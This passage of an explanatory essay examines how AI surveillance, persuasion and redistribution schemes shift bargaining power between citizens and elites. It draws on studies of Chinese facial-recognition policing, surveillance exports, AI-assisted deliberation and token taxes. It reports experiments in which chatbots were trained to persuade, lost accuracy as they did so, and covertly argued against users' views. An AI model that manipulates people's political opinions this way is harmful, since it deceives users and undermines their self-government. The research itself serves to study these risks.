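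Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected their formal result about when elites choose to extend the vote, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the correction. The arithmetic above depends only on the simpler point that people place little value on a payment they expect to receive in few of the years ahead.

For people who already live in a democracy, the most important assumption in the model is that the elite can't take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson defend it by arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have voting rights and parties. AI policing could make excluding them easier. If a government could cancel elections and easily put down the protests that followed, the vote would be no more reliable than a promise from the elite.

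### Revolutions abroad and votes at home

The threat of a revolt that never happened is hard to measure, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, counted revolutions in other countries. A revolution in Paris could encourage radicals in Copenhagen and frighten the Danish king, even if nothing else in Denmark had changed. In March 1848, as revolution spread across central Europe, the king promised reform to a crowd outside his palace. Britain's Lord Grey told Parliament in the early 1830s that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

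Aidt and Jensen studied Europe between 1820 and 1938. In 12 western European countries, an additional revolution elsewhere was associated with a rise of almost 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote. In their analysis of when reforms happened, an additional revolution was associated with 75% higher odds of a reform, which would raise a 4% chance of reform in a given year to about 7%.

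Because liberal ideas might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms, Aidt and Jensen controlled for changes that affected all of Europe at once and for the number of liberal writers in each country, and the result held. They also calculated that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole effect. This makes it likely, though not certain, that fear of revolution helped to extend the vote. But Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that most countries also had large demonstrations that led to no obvious reform.

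Cheap repression could reverse the effect. In Aidt and Jensen's model, an elite that fears revolution extends the vote only if democracy would cost it less than repression. For example, if democracy would cost the elite 40 a year, or 400 in total when it discounts the future as the citizens do, it prefers any crackdown that costs less than 400. If AI makes crackdowns cheap enough, news of a revolution in a neighbouring country would lead to more arrests instead of wider voting rights. Nineteenth-century Europe is therefore a poor guide to how a government with modern surveillance would respond.

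### How surveillance deters protest

A large crowd normally protects the people in it. If the police can arrest 500 people in a day, each person faces a 50% risk of arrest in a crowd of 1,000 but only a 1% risk in a crowd of 50,000. People therefore protest only if they expect many others to join them. Acemoglu and Robinson leave out this coordination problem by treating the poor as a single player.

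Facial recognition removes much of the safety of protesting in a large crowd, because the police can identify people from recordings and visit them over the following months. If cameras identify 40% of a crowd and the state can punish everyone it identifies, each person's risk of punishment is 40%, however many others came.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state with advanced AI could stop unrest before it puts any pressure on the government. They describe revolution as a last resort that people have always had. Surveillance used to require many people. East Germany's secret police, for example, had about 91,000 staff and many more informers to watch a population of 16 million.

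### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence that AI suppresses protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local governments bought. Of almost 3 million government contracts, 28,023 were purchases by police and other security agencies from companies that make facial-recognition AI. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

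Local security agencies bought more AI in the three months after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Fast-growing cities might have had more unrest and bought more technology anyway, so the study used the weather to identify unrest unrelated to a city's growth.

The study relies on days when people are already protesting somewhere in China. On such a day, a thunderstorm in one city can affect whether people there protest too, but is unlikely to affect police purchases in any other way. The researchers combined 18 weather measurements with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere that day, and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. This predicted unrest raised police purchases of AI by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

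Cities with more unrest buy more police AI, which makes it hard to tell whether the AI works. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how strongly weather that favours unrest affected unrest in cities with different amounts of AI. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. More AI together with more high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run cities having more technology and less unrest.

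The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the true effect could be much smaller. It also covers only unrest that news organisations reported, and it can't show whether people who didn't protest were satisfied or afraid. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their study is still much stronger than most evidence on this subject, because it measures changes in protest as well as government purchases.

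Police forces that had bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and more of the recruits went into desk jobs. This is an early sign that AI can reduce the number of people whose obedience a ruler needs.

Repression also helped the companies. In the two years after winning its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have (49% more), about five of them for commercial customers. These firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. They may have benefited from the money and access to police data. Gartzke's exception for knowledge work may therefore protect few people, because a state can pay a few thousand engineers for ideas that help it control everyone else.

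### Exports and language models

Other governments can buy these systems without having their own AI industry. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, but established democracies were not. The autocracies and weak democracies didn't buy more of other advanced technologies from China in those years.

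Some countries' political institutions declined around the time they bought Chinese surveillance systems, but this doesn't show that the technology caused the decline. A government that is becoming more repressive would probably buy surveillance equipment and weaken the courts at the same time. Established democracies that imported Chinese systems saw no decline in the quality of their elections, so the technology's effect seems to depend on who controls it.

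Language models could do the reading and listening that once required large staffs. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes accounts, since banned by OpenAI, whose users had ChatGPT debug a tool for monitoring social media and write promotional material for it. The material explained how the tool's output could go to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests abroad. Russia's Oculus system detects forbidden content automatically and helps monitor the people who share it.

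Surveillance can be heaviest for people who have no vote in the state that watches them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites a report that Israel used Microsoft's cloud to surveil Palestinians on the scale of "a million calls an hour". Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit in September 2025 after reviewing the allegations. Israel may find another supplier, though, as the US military did after Google left Project Maven.

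All of this shows what governments want and can buy. None of the evidence on language models measures whether fewer people protested, so it is much weaker than the evidence on facial recognition in China.

### Rulers who do not know what people think

Repression can leave a ruler badly informed. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd in Bucharest that he expected to support him, but the crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain why a ruler whom everyone fears has reason to be afraid.

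Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 40% chance of being popular, and a crowd cheers. If nobody ever cheered an unpopular ruler, the cheering would prove the ruler was popular. But if fear makes people cheer an unpopular ruler nine times out of ten, the cheering raises the estimate only to 43%. The ruler can send in the security forces, perhaps needlessly, or trust the crowd and risk being overthrown.

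In the model of Gehlbach and colleagues, a highly repressive ruler can escape this dilemma by cracking down whenever there is doubt, because the security forces are already in place and easy to use. Cheap AI policing could therefore make ignorance less dangerous for the ruler without making the ruler better informed. Citizens would still suffer from the ruler's ignorance, because a government that doesn't know what they want may fail to offer it even when it could easily do so. Citizens may also not know how many others agree with them.

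If people praise a policy in public because they are afraid, a model trained on their posts will predict that they like it. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem": the more a state represses, the less useful information its data contain. Yang argues that more data and computing power can't solve it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that censorship systems have fewer examples of dissent to learn from when people stop expressing it, and that people who still express it invent new puns and euphemisms. Posts from foreign platforms fill only part of the gap.

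People can hide their opinions from AI more easily than their behaviour. Someone who praises the government online may still have to take a train to a protest. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that China's surveillance draws on data from transport and payment systems, which people can't easily avoid. This surveillance also depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, so AI has not yet replaced the people who run it.

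Even with good data, rulers face a difficult choice about how many people to treat as suspects. In a city of 10 million with 1,000 protest organisers, a system that catches 95% of the organisers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 950 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. A system with a higher threshold for flagging people, which catches 60% of organisers and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other people, would flag only about 1,000 innocent people but miss 400 organisers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that false alarms cause a backlash while missed threats leave the ruler exposed, and that China alternates between tightening control and abruptly loosening it.

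In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against COVID lockdowns despite surveillance cameras. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, and police traced some of the protesters through their phones. The virus was already becoming very hard to contain, so the protests may not have been decisive. Even if they did force the change, people gained no lasting say over policy.

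### What AI offers protesters

AI can do work that a movement would otherwise need money or specialists for, such as translating leaflets, explaining laws and sorting evidence. During Kenya's protests in 2024, developers built chatbots that answered questions about the tax bill and listed politicians' corruption cases. Human rights investigators have used image recognition to search huge collections of war videos for banned weapons. In 2020 a developer published a video showing how software might identify masked riot police in Belarus, a method the police used themselves.

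Chatbots can also give people information that their government wants to hide. Truex's *Will AI create permanent dictatorships* describes the hope that chatbots will undermine dictatorships because they are difficult to censor. That hope is weaker where the state controls which chatbots people can use. A chatbot that keeps records of people's questions could also become another source of information for the police. After the Kenyan protests, several government critics who had shared AI-made images of the president went missing.

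Protesters in Kenya found AI useful, but they might have succeeded without it. In Nepal, the government blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025. Police killed 19 people on the first day of the protests that followed, and the protests brought down the prime minister within days. Young protesters then used Discord, a chat service, to debate who should lead an interim government, and the former chief justice they favoured was appointed. Easy communication seems to have mattered a great deal, whether or not protesters used AI.

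The best estimate of how much technology can help protesters comes from a study of an earlier technology, the social network VK, during the Russian protests of 2011 (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020). VK's early spread depended partly on which cities its founder's fellow students came from. The study found that 10% more users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. This evidence is about as convincing as the evidence on facial recognition, and it shows that technology can strengthen protest even under an autocrat. But VK put people in touch with one another, and AI that writes or translates for them may not have the same effect.

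Personalised feeds could make protest harder to organise. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) argues that people using them can't see that everyone else has received the same message, as people in a city square can. A million people could then share a grievance without knowing that the others would act. This result is theoretical, and Nepal is a counterexample, since protesters there quickly found one another online.

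Protests that are easy to organise may put less pressure on a government. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that the months of work behind the 1963 March on Washington showed the authorities how much else the movement could do, whereas a crowd that gathers through social media may have no organisation behind it. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns to remove a government succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% did in the 2010s. Chenoweth's explanations include smaller campaigns, too much reliance on street demonstrations and governments that have learned how to respond. Most of this decline came before capable AI, so AI can't be the main cause. But the decline does show that easier organising hasn't been enough to keep protest effective.

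On present evidence, AI has helped governments more than protesters. The Chinese study found less unrest where police had more AI, while the cases of protesters using AI have no comparison group. Because governments started earlier and spend far more, some of the difference may reflect how little researchers have studied protesters' use of AI.

### Finding common ground

A movement that can't agree on its demands is easy to divide. In the first example, the elite has to offer 20 to prevent a revolt. If half the citizens would settle for a payment of 5 and the rest can't revolt alone, the elite can prevent the revolt for much less. AI that helps people agree could therefore give them bargaining power even if it didn't help them gather.

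Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this kind of AI with the Habermas machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them, so that the system could choose one with broad support. The participants then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

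More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The results held in an online citizens' assembly that reflected the British population. The human mediators were ordinary participants, though, so professional mediators might have done better.

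The participants in these careful experiments were not bargaining with anyone. They had no opponent trying to divide them, and nothing happened to them if they disagreed. A real movement would also have to trust whoever ran the system, since its opponents could use a record of what each member would accept. An autocrat could use the same system to learn the opinions that people are afraid to express in public.

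Taiwan has used AI-assisted deliberation to make policy. In 2024 its government asked about 450 citizens to discuss online scams that used faked images of celebrities, and software helped moderate the discussion. Later that year the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers. Yang describes such meetings, known as alignment assemblies, as an early experiment in applying democratic principles to AI. The citizens in Taiwan got a law because an elected government wanted their advice, and they had no means of forcing an unwilling government to act.

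## Leverage that does not depend on being needed

Pensioners, shareholders and people with legal rights often get their way even though nobody needs their work or military service. Pensioners can vote out a government that cuts pensions. Shareholders can sue directors who take a company's money, and can refuse to buy its next issue of shares. A tenant with a lease can stay in a flat that the landlord would rather let to someone else.

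These protections depend on other people's support. Courts protect small shareholders partly because large investors want the same rules, and workers accept the cost of pensions partly because they expect to retire. The protections can fail when more powerful people want something else. Greek pensioners could still vote after 2010, but their governments repeatedly cut pensions because foreign creditors demanded it. In 1942 the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, and the Supreme Court upheld the order that removed them from their homes.

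If AI did nearly all the work, most people would be in the pensioners' position. They would have bargaining power only if they could withhold something that others could not easily take from them.

### Votes and courts

Voters can refuse to re-elect politicians, however little they contribute to the economy. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) rely on this power in *How to Count AIs*, where they propose that AI systems run registered companies owned by people. Such companies could come to control much of the economy, but Arbel and colleagues expect people to keep the power to tax and license them and to bar AI from critical sectors. They also want a public register of these companies, so that the law can trace an AI's actions back to the people who own it.

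Courts can hold a government to its laws only while officials obey rulings and politicians don't change the laws. Kenya's government, for example, introduced a bill to change the law soon after Facebook's moderators won their appeal.

A ruler with automated police could cancel elections. People with enough money might not need to cancel them if they could change what voters want.

Kunievsky's *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs a majority for every policy but can pay to shift public opinion. In each period the elite learns which of two policies it wants, and in the next period it may want the other one. Large shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones.

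Suppose shifting public opinion costs the square of the number of percentage points moved, getting its way is worth 1,000 to the elite, and 80% of the public already supports what the elite wants. Next year, the elite has an even chance of wanting the opposite. It would then have to win over 30 points of the public at a cost of 900, or 450 on average. If it spends 100 now to lower support to 70%, next year's shift would cost only 400, or 200 on average. This reduces the total expected cost from 450 to 300, so the elite gains by dividing a public that agrees with it.

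Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that cheaper persuasion produces the split faster. If persuasion cost ten times as much in the example, the elite would not try to change opinion. "Polarization" here means only that the public is evenly divided, not that the two halves dislike each other.

Rivals who take turns in power may do the opposite, because an evenly split public is easy for the next government to win over. In the example, a majority of 82% is safe, since overturning it would cost more than the 1,000 a rival would gain. But if AI cut the cost of persuasion by three-quarters, overturning even unanimous support would cost only 625, so no majority would be safe.

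Votes decide every policy in this model, but they restrain the elite only to the extent that changing people's minds is expensive. The model probably understates voters' power, because its citizens never organise or argue back, and its opposition can't campaign until it takes office. The size of any understatement depends on how well AI persuades people.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

AI persuades people well once they are talking to it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than tailoring arguments to the person or using a larger model. The methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

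In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers.

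Campaigns have usually needed many people to argue for them, and those people could refuse. AI reduces that need, much as it could reduce a ruler's need for soldiers.

AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The experimental set-ups that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised. AI might therefore affect elections more by getting supporters to vote than by converting opponents.

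All these participants were paid to talk with a persuasive chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to a chatbot they had built, then instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single open argument about the subject. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to tell from zero, and the open argument would shift it by 21 points.

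The hidden campaign failed partly because basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the targeted users never saw it mentioned. Those who did see it changed their opinions little, and users in the targeted group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues did not train a model specially for such a campaign, as a company could, but they chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to change.

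For now, persuading a whole electorate is much harder than persuading someone who has agreed to talk. If 5% of voters had the open conversation and were as easy to persuade as these participants, the total shift would be about one point. That could decide a close election, but it is far from the cheap control of opinion in Kunievsky's model. Lobbying may be a bigger threat to the vote than chatbots are, because outsiders can test a chatbot for bias more easily than they can see what AI companies say to politicians in private.

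### Owning a share of AI

Ownership could give people an income that doesn't depend on their work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare ways to share income once AI can do every essential task. In their model, AI software then becomes abundant, chips and robots are scarce, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the chips and robots. Capital is spread much less evenly than brainpower, since a few people own most of it.

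A basic income leaves that ownership unchanged. Growiec and colleagues prefer "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a claim on the capital itself, so that what people hold grows as the capital does. If a basic income starts at 20% of national income and then stays fixed while the economy quadruples, its share falls to 5% without any vote to cut it. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby against raising it in line with capital income.

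| What people receive | What they could withhold | Who could take it away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash payments | Votes at elections | The legislature, by cutting the payment or failing to raise it |
| Dividends from a public wealth fund | Votes at elections | The government that runs the fund |
| Personal shares | Money for new share issues, and shareholder votes if the shares carry them | The government, by taxing or seizing them |
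| Personal rights to computing power | The computing power | The government, or whoever makes and houses the chips |

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a public oil fund since 1982. The state's constitution protects the fund's principal, but an ordinary law set the dividend. In 1999, 83% of voters opposed letting the government spend part of the fund's earnings. Governor Bill Walker nonetheless halved the dividend to $1,022 in 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, and the state's supreme court ruled a year later that the payment depends on the annual budget. Alaskans then elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount, but the legislature kept paying less. Alaskans' votes have preserved the dividend, but the 2025 payment was $1,000, the same as in 1982 despite four decades of inflation.

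Personal shares are harder to cut, because they are legally the citizen's property. But a right to income does not always come with a vote. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public gives public shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune. A trust elects most of the board, and its members cannot directly own the company's stock. On almost all other matters, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. If a government bought 40% of the stock for its citizens, they would get 40% of any dividends but could not outvote the founders on those matters. This may suit people who trust the founders more than they trust investors, but it gives citizens no leverage.

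Growiec and colleagues would also stop people from selling or accumulating their basic capital, because the capital would otherwise soon become as concentrated as other wealth. This would protect poor people from selling cheaply in an emergency, but it would also mean that citizens couldn't threaten to sell.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that governments that share out wealth could later withhold it. They suggest that states also give each citizen a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that citizen could switch on or lease to others. People could then withhold computing power as workers withhold labour.

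As with a strike, this would work only if many people took part. Suppose the keys control half of a country's computing power. If 1% of citizens switch theirs off, the country loses 0.5% of its computing power, which hardly anyone would notice, but if 60% do, it loses 30%. Someone living on the lease income would find it hard to join. But citizens could use the computing power themselves, perhaps to run AI agents that act for them, so they would have a better fallback than most strikers.

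No country has tried this, and a government could easily get around it by letting data centre owners install chips without keys when they replace the old ones.

### Taxes on AI

A token tax is a tax on AI model use, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose charging it at the point of sale as a percentage of the price, such as 10%. The company that supplies the computing power would check the count and report the tax. If the count couldn't be checked from outside, the company would charge a standard rate, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's workings.

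The tax would go to the country where people use the AI. This would help countries like the Philippines, which can't easily tax the profits of American AI companies. But Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses buy as an input, to avoid discouraging investment. An American firm that replaced its Filipino call centre with software would therefore not owe the Philippines this tax. People who run open-weight models on their own computers would also be hard to tax, a problem that Irwin and colleagues leave for further research.

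Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax could reduce inequality at first but would matter less over time, because it falls on software, whose share of income shrinks in their model as hardware becomes the scarce input. A tax on capital, including chips and robots, would keep its base, although owners could move some of that capital abroad.

People gain little leverage over a government from income that it can stop paying at will, whatever it taxes. Suppose the government pays a household 100 and the household spends 20 on AI services. A 10% token tax on those services returns 2 to the government. The government would therefore lose only 2 if the household stopped buying them, while the household would lose 100 if the payments stopped.

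The payment would help more against an employer. An unconditional payment adds the same amount to the worker's income with or without the job, so in the base case the wage stays at 70. But it lets the worker wait longer for a better offer. In the earlier haggling example, a basic income that cut the worker's loss per round of delay from 20% to 10% would raise the worker's share from 17% to about 31%.

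How much income people receive also depends on what the government promises. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* compares two goals. Keeping displaced workers at their old standard of living requires a tax rate that rises at first and later falls, because the economy outgrows the cost. Giving them an equal share of the gains requires a rate that keeps rising. If displaced workers used to receive 20 out of 100 and output grows to 300, the first goal requires 20 and the second requires 60. With 20, they would be no poorer than before, but their share of output would have fallen from 20% to about 7%.

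The money may also arrive too late. In the model, a company with a monopoly on AI makes too little profit at first to compensate the people it displaces, so the government would also have to tax the well-paid workers who build AI. Those workers are unusually well placed to resist the tax because AI companies badly need them.

### AI that keeps people useful

Another approach is to keep people's work needed, so that they can still bargain by withholding it. Drago and Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse that societies can choose which of the possible technologies to build. They want developers to favour AI that helps people create value for themselves, because they distrust any arrangement that leaves people comfortable but powerless.

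They use weapons as a historical comparison. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot riders could dominate the battlefield. Iron allowed rulers to arm much larger armies, and both power and wealth became less concentrated. This supports the idea that technology affects who has power. But nobody developed iron in order to spread power, so the example provides little evidence about whether governments can steer technology to that end.

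In Growiec and colleagues' model, people keep a substantial share of income as long as some essential tasks require human work. That work is the bottleneck, so its value rises as everything else becomes cheaper. Once AI can do the last of those tasks, labour's share of income falls towards zero. An AI tool that assists a nurse therefore protects the nurse's bargaining power only until a machine can do the nursing.

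Governments could pay for research on AI that assists workers, buy it for their own hospitals and schools, or stop taxing labour more heavily than machines. Suppose a firm would gain 30 from AI that replaces its staff and 25 from AI that assists them. A subsidy of 6 for AI that assists staff would change the firm's choice. If the gain from replacement later rises to 60 and the gain from assistance stays at 25, the subsidy would have to exceed 35. Rival firms and countries would have a growing reason to choose replacement too, so this policy probably delays replacement but can't protect people permanently by itself.

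People may always want some services from other people, even if machines could do the work just as well. Parents may want a human teacher, and an audience may want a human singer. A better machine would not remove that preference, so leverage based on it is more durable than leverage based on a skill.

But being wanted does not guarantee bargaining power. In 1911 Britain employed more than a million domestic servants, but they worked long hours for low pay. Their position improved when factories, shops and offices offered them other jobs. If machines did most other work and a few owners had most of the money, many people would be competing to serve a small number of rich customers. Demand for human service protects workers best when many customers have money to spend, so this protection depends partly on how widely people share ownership of AI.

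### Acting while people are still needed

Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so, and Arbel and colleagues argue for building laws for AI agents now, while the agents are limited. The reasoning follows from the intelligence curse. Workers and taxpayers can still trade their cooperation for protection, but they will have less to trade if governments come to depend on AI for revenue.

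A government that no longer needs people could break the promises it made when it needed them. Acting early therefore helps only if the protection is hard to undo later. Alaska gives some support for relying on constitutions. The constitutionally protected fund survived the state's budget crisis, while the dividend, set by ordinary law, shrank. But Alaska is one state with independent courts and a federal government above it, and its residents could still vote.

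Protections that are hard to undo are also hard to correct if they turn out to be mistakes. A country that in 2026 guaranteed its people the revenue from a token tax might find that the tax raised little by the time they needed it. A guaranteed share of capital income would be safer on Growiec and colleagues' account, but that account could be wrong about which inputs become scarce.

Protections that slow AI could hurt poor people most. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, a monopolist that restricts the use of AI limits the fall in displaced workers' wages, but also leaves a government less to redistribute. The losses could be larger in poor countries. For example, a child in Sierra Leone who leaves school in 2028 would not benefit from an AI tutor that arrives in 2030.

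This objection is strong against heavy taxes on AI use or rules that delay it. It is much weaker against a public fund, independent courts or audits of chatbots, none of which has to slow AI down. Mistakes in these protections are also less harmful, because voters can cut a tax or contribution rate that turns out to be too high if they still control the government. If they wait until nobody needs their work, they may have no way to get the fund. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for rules that fix people's claim in a constitution and let later governments adjust the rate within limits.
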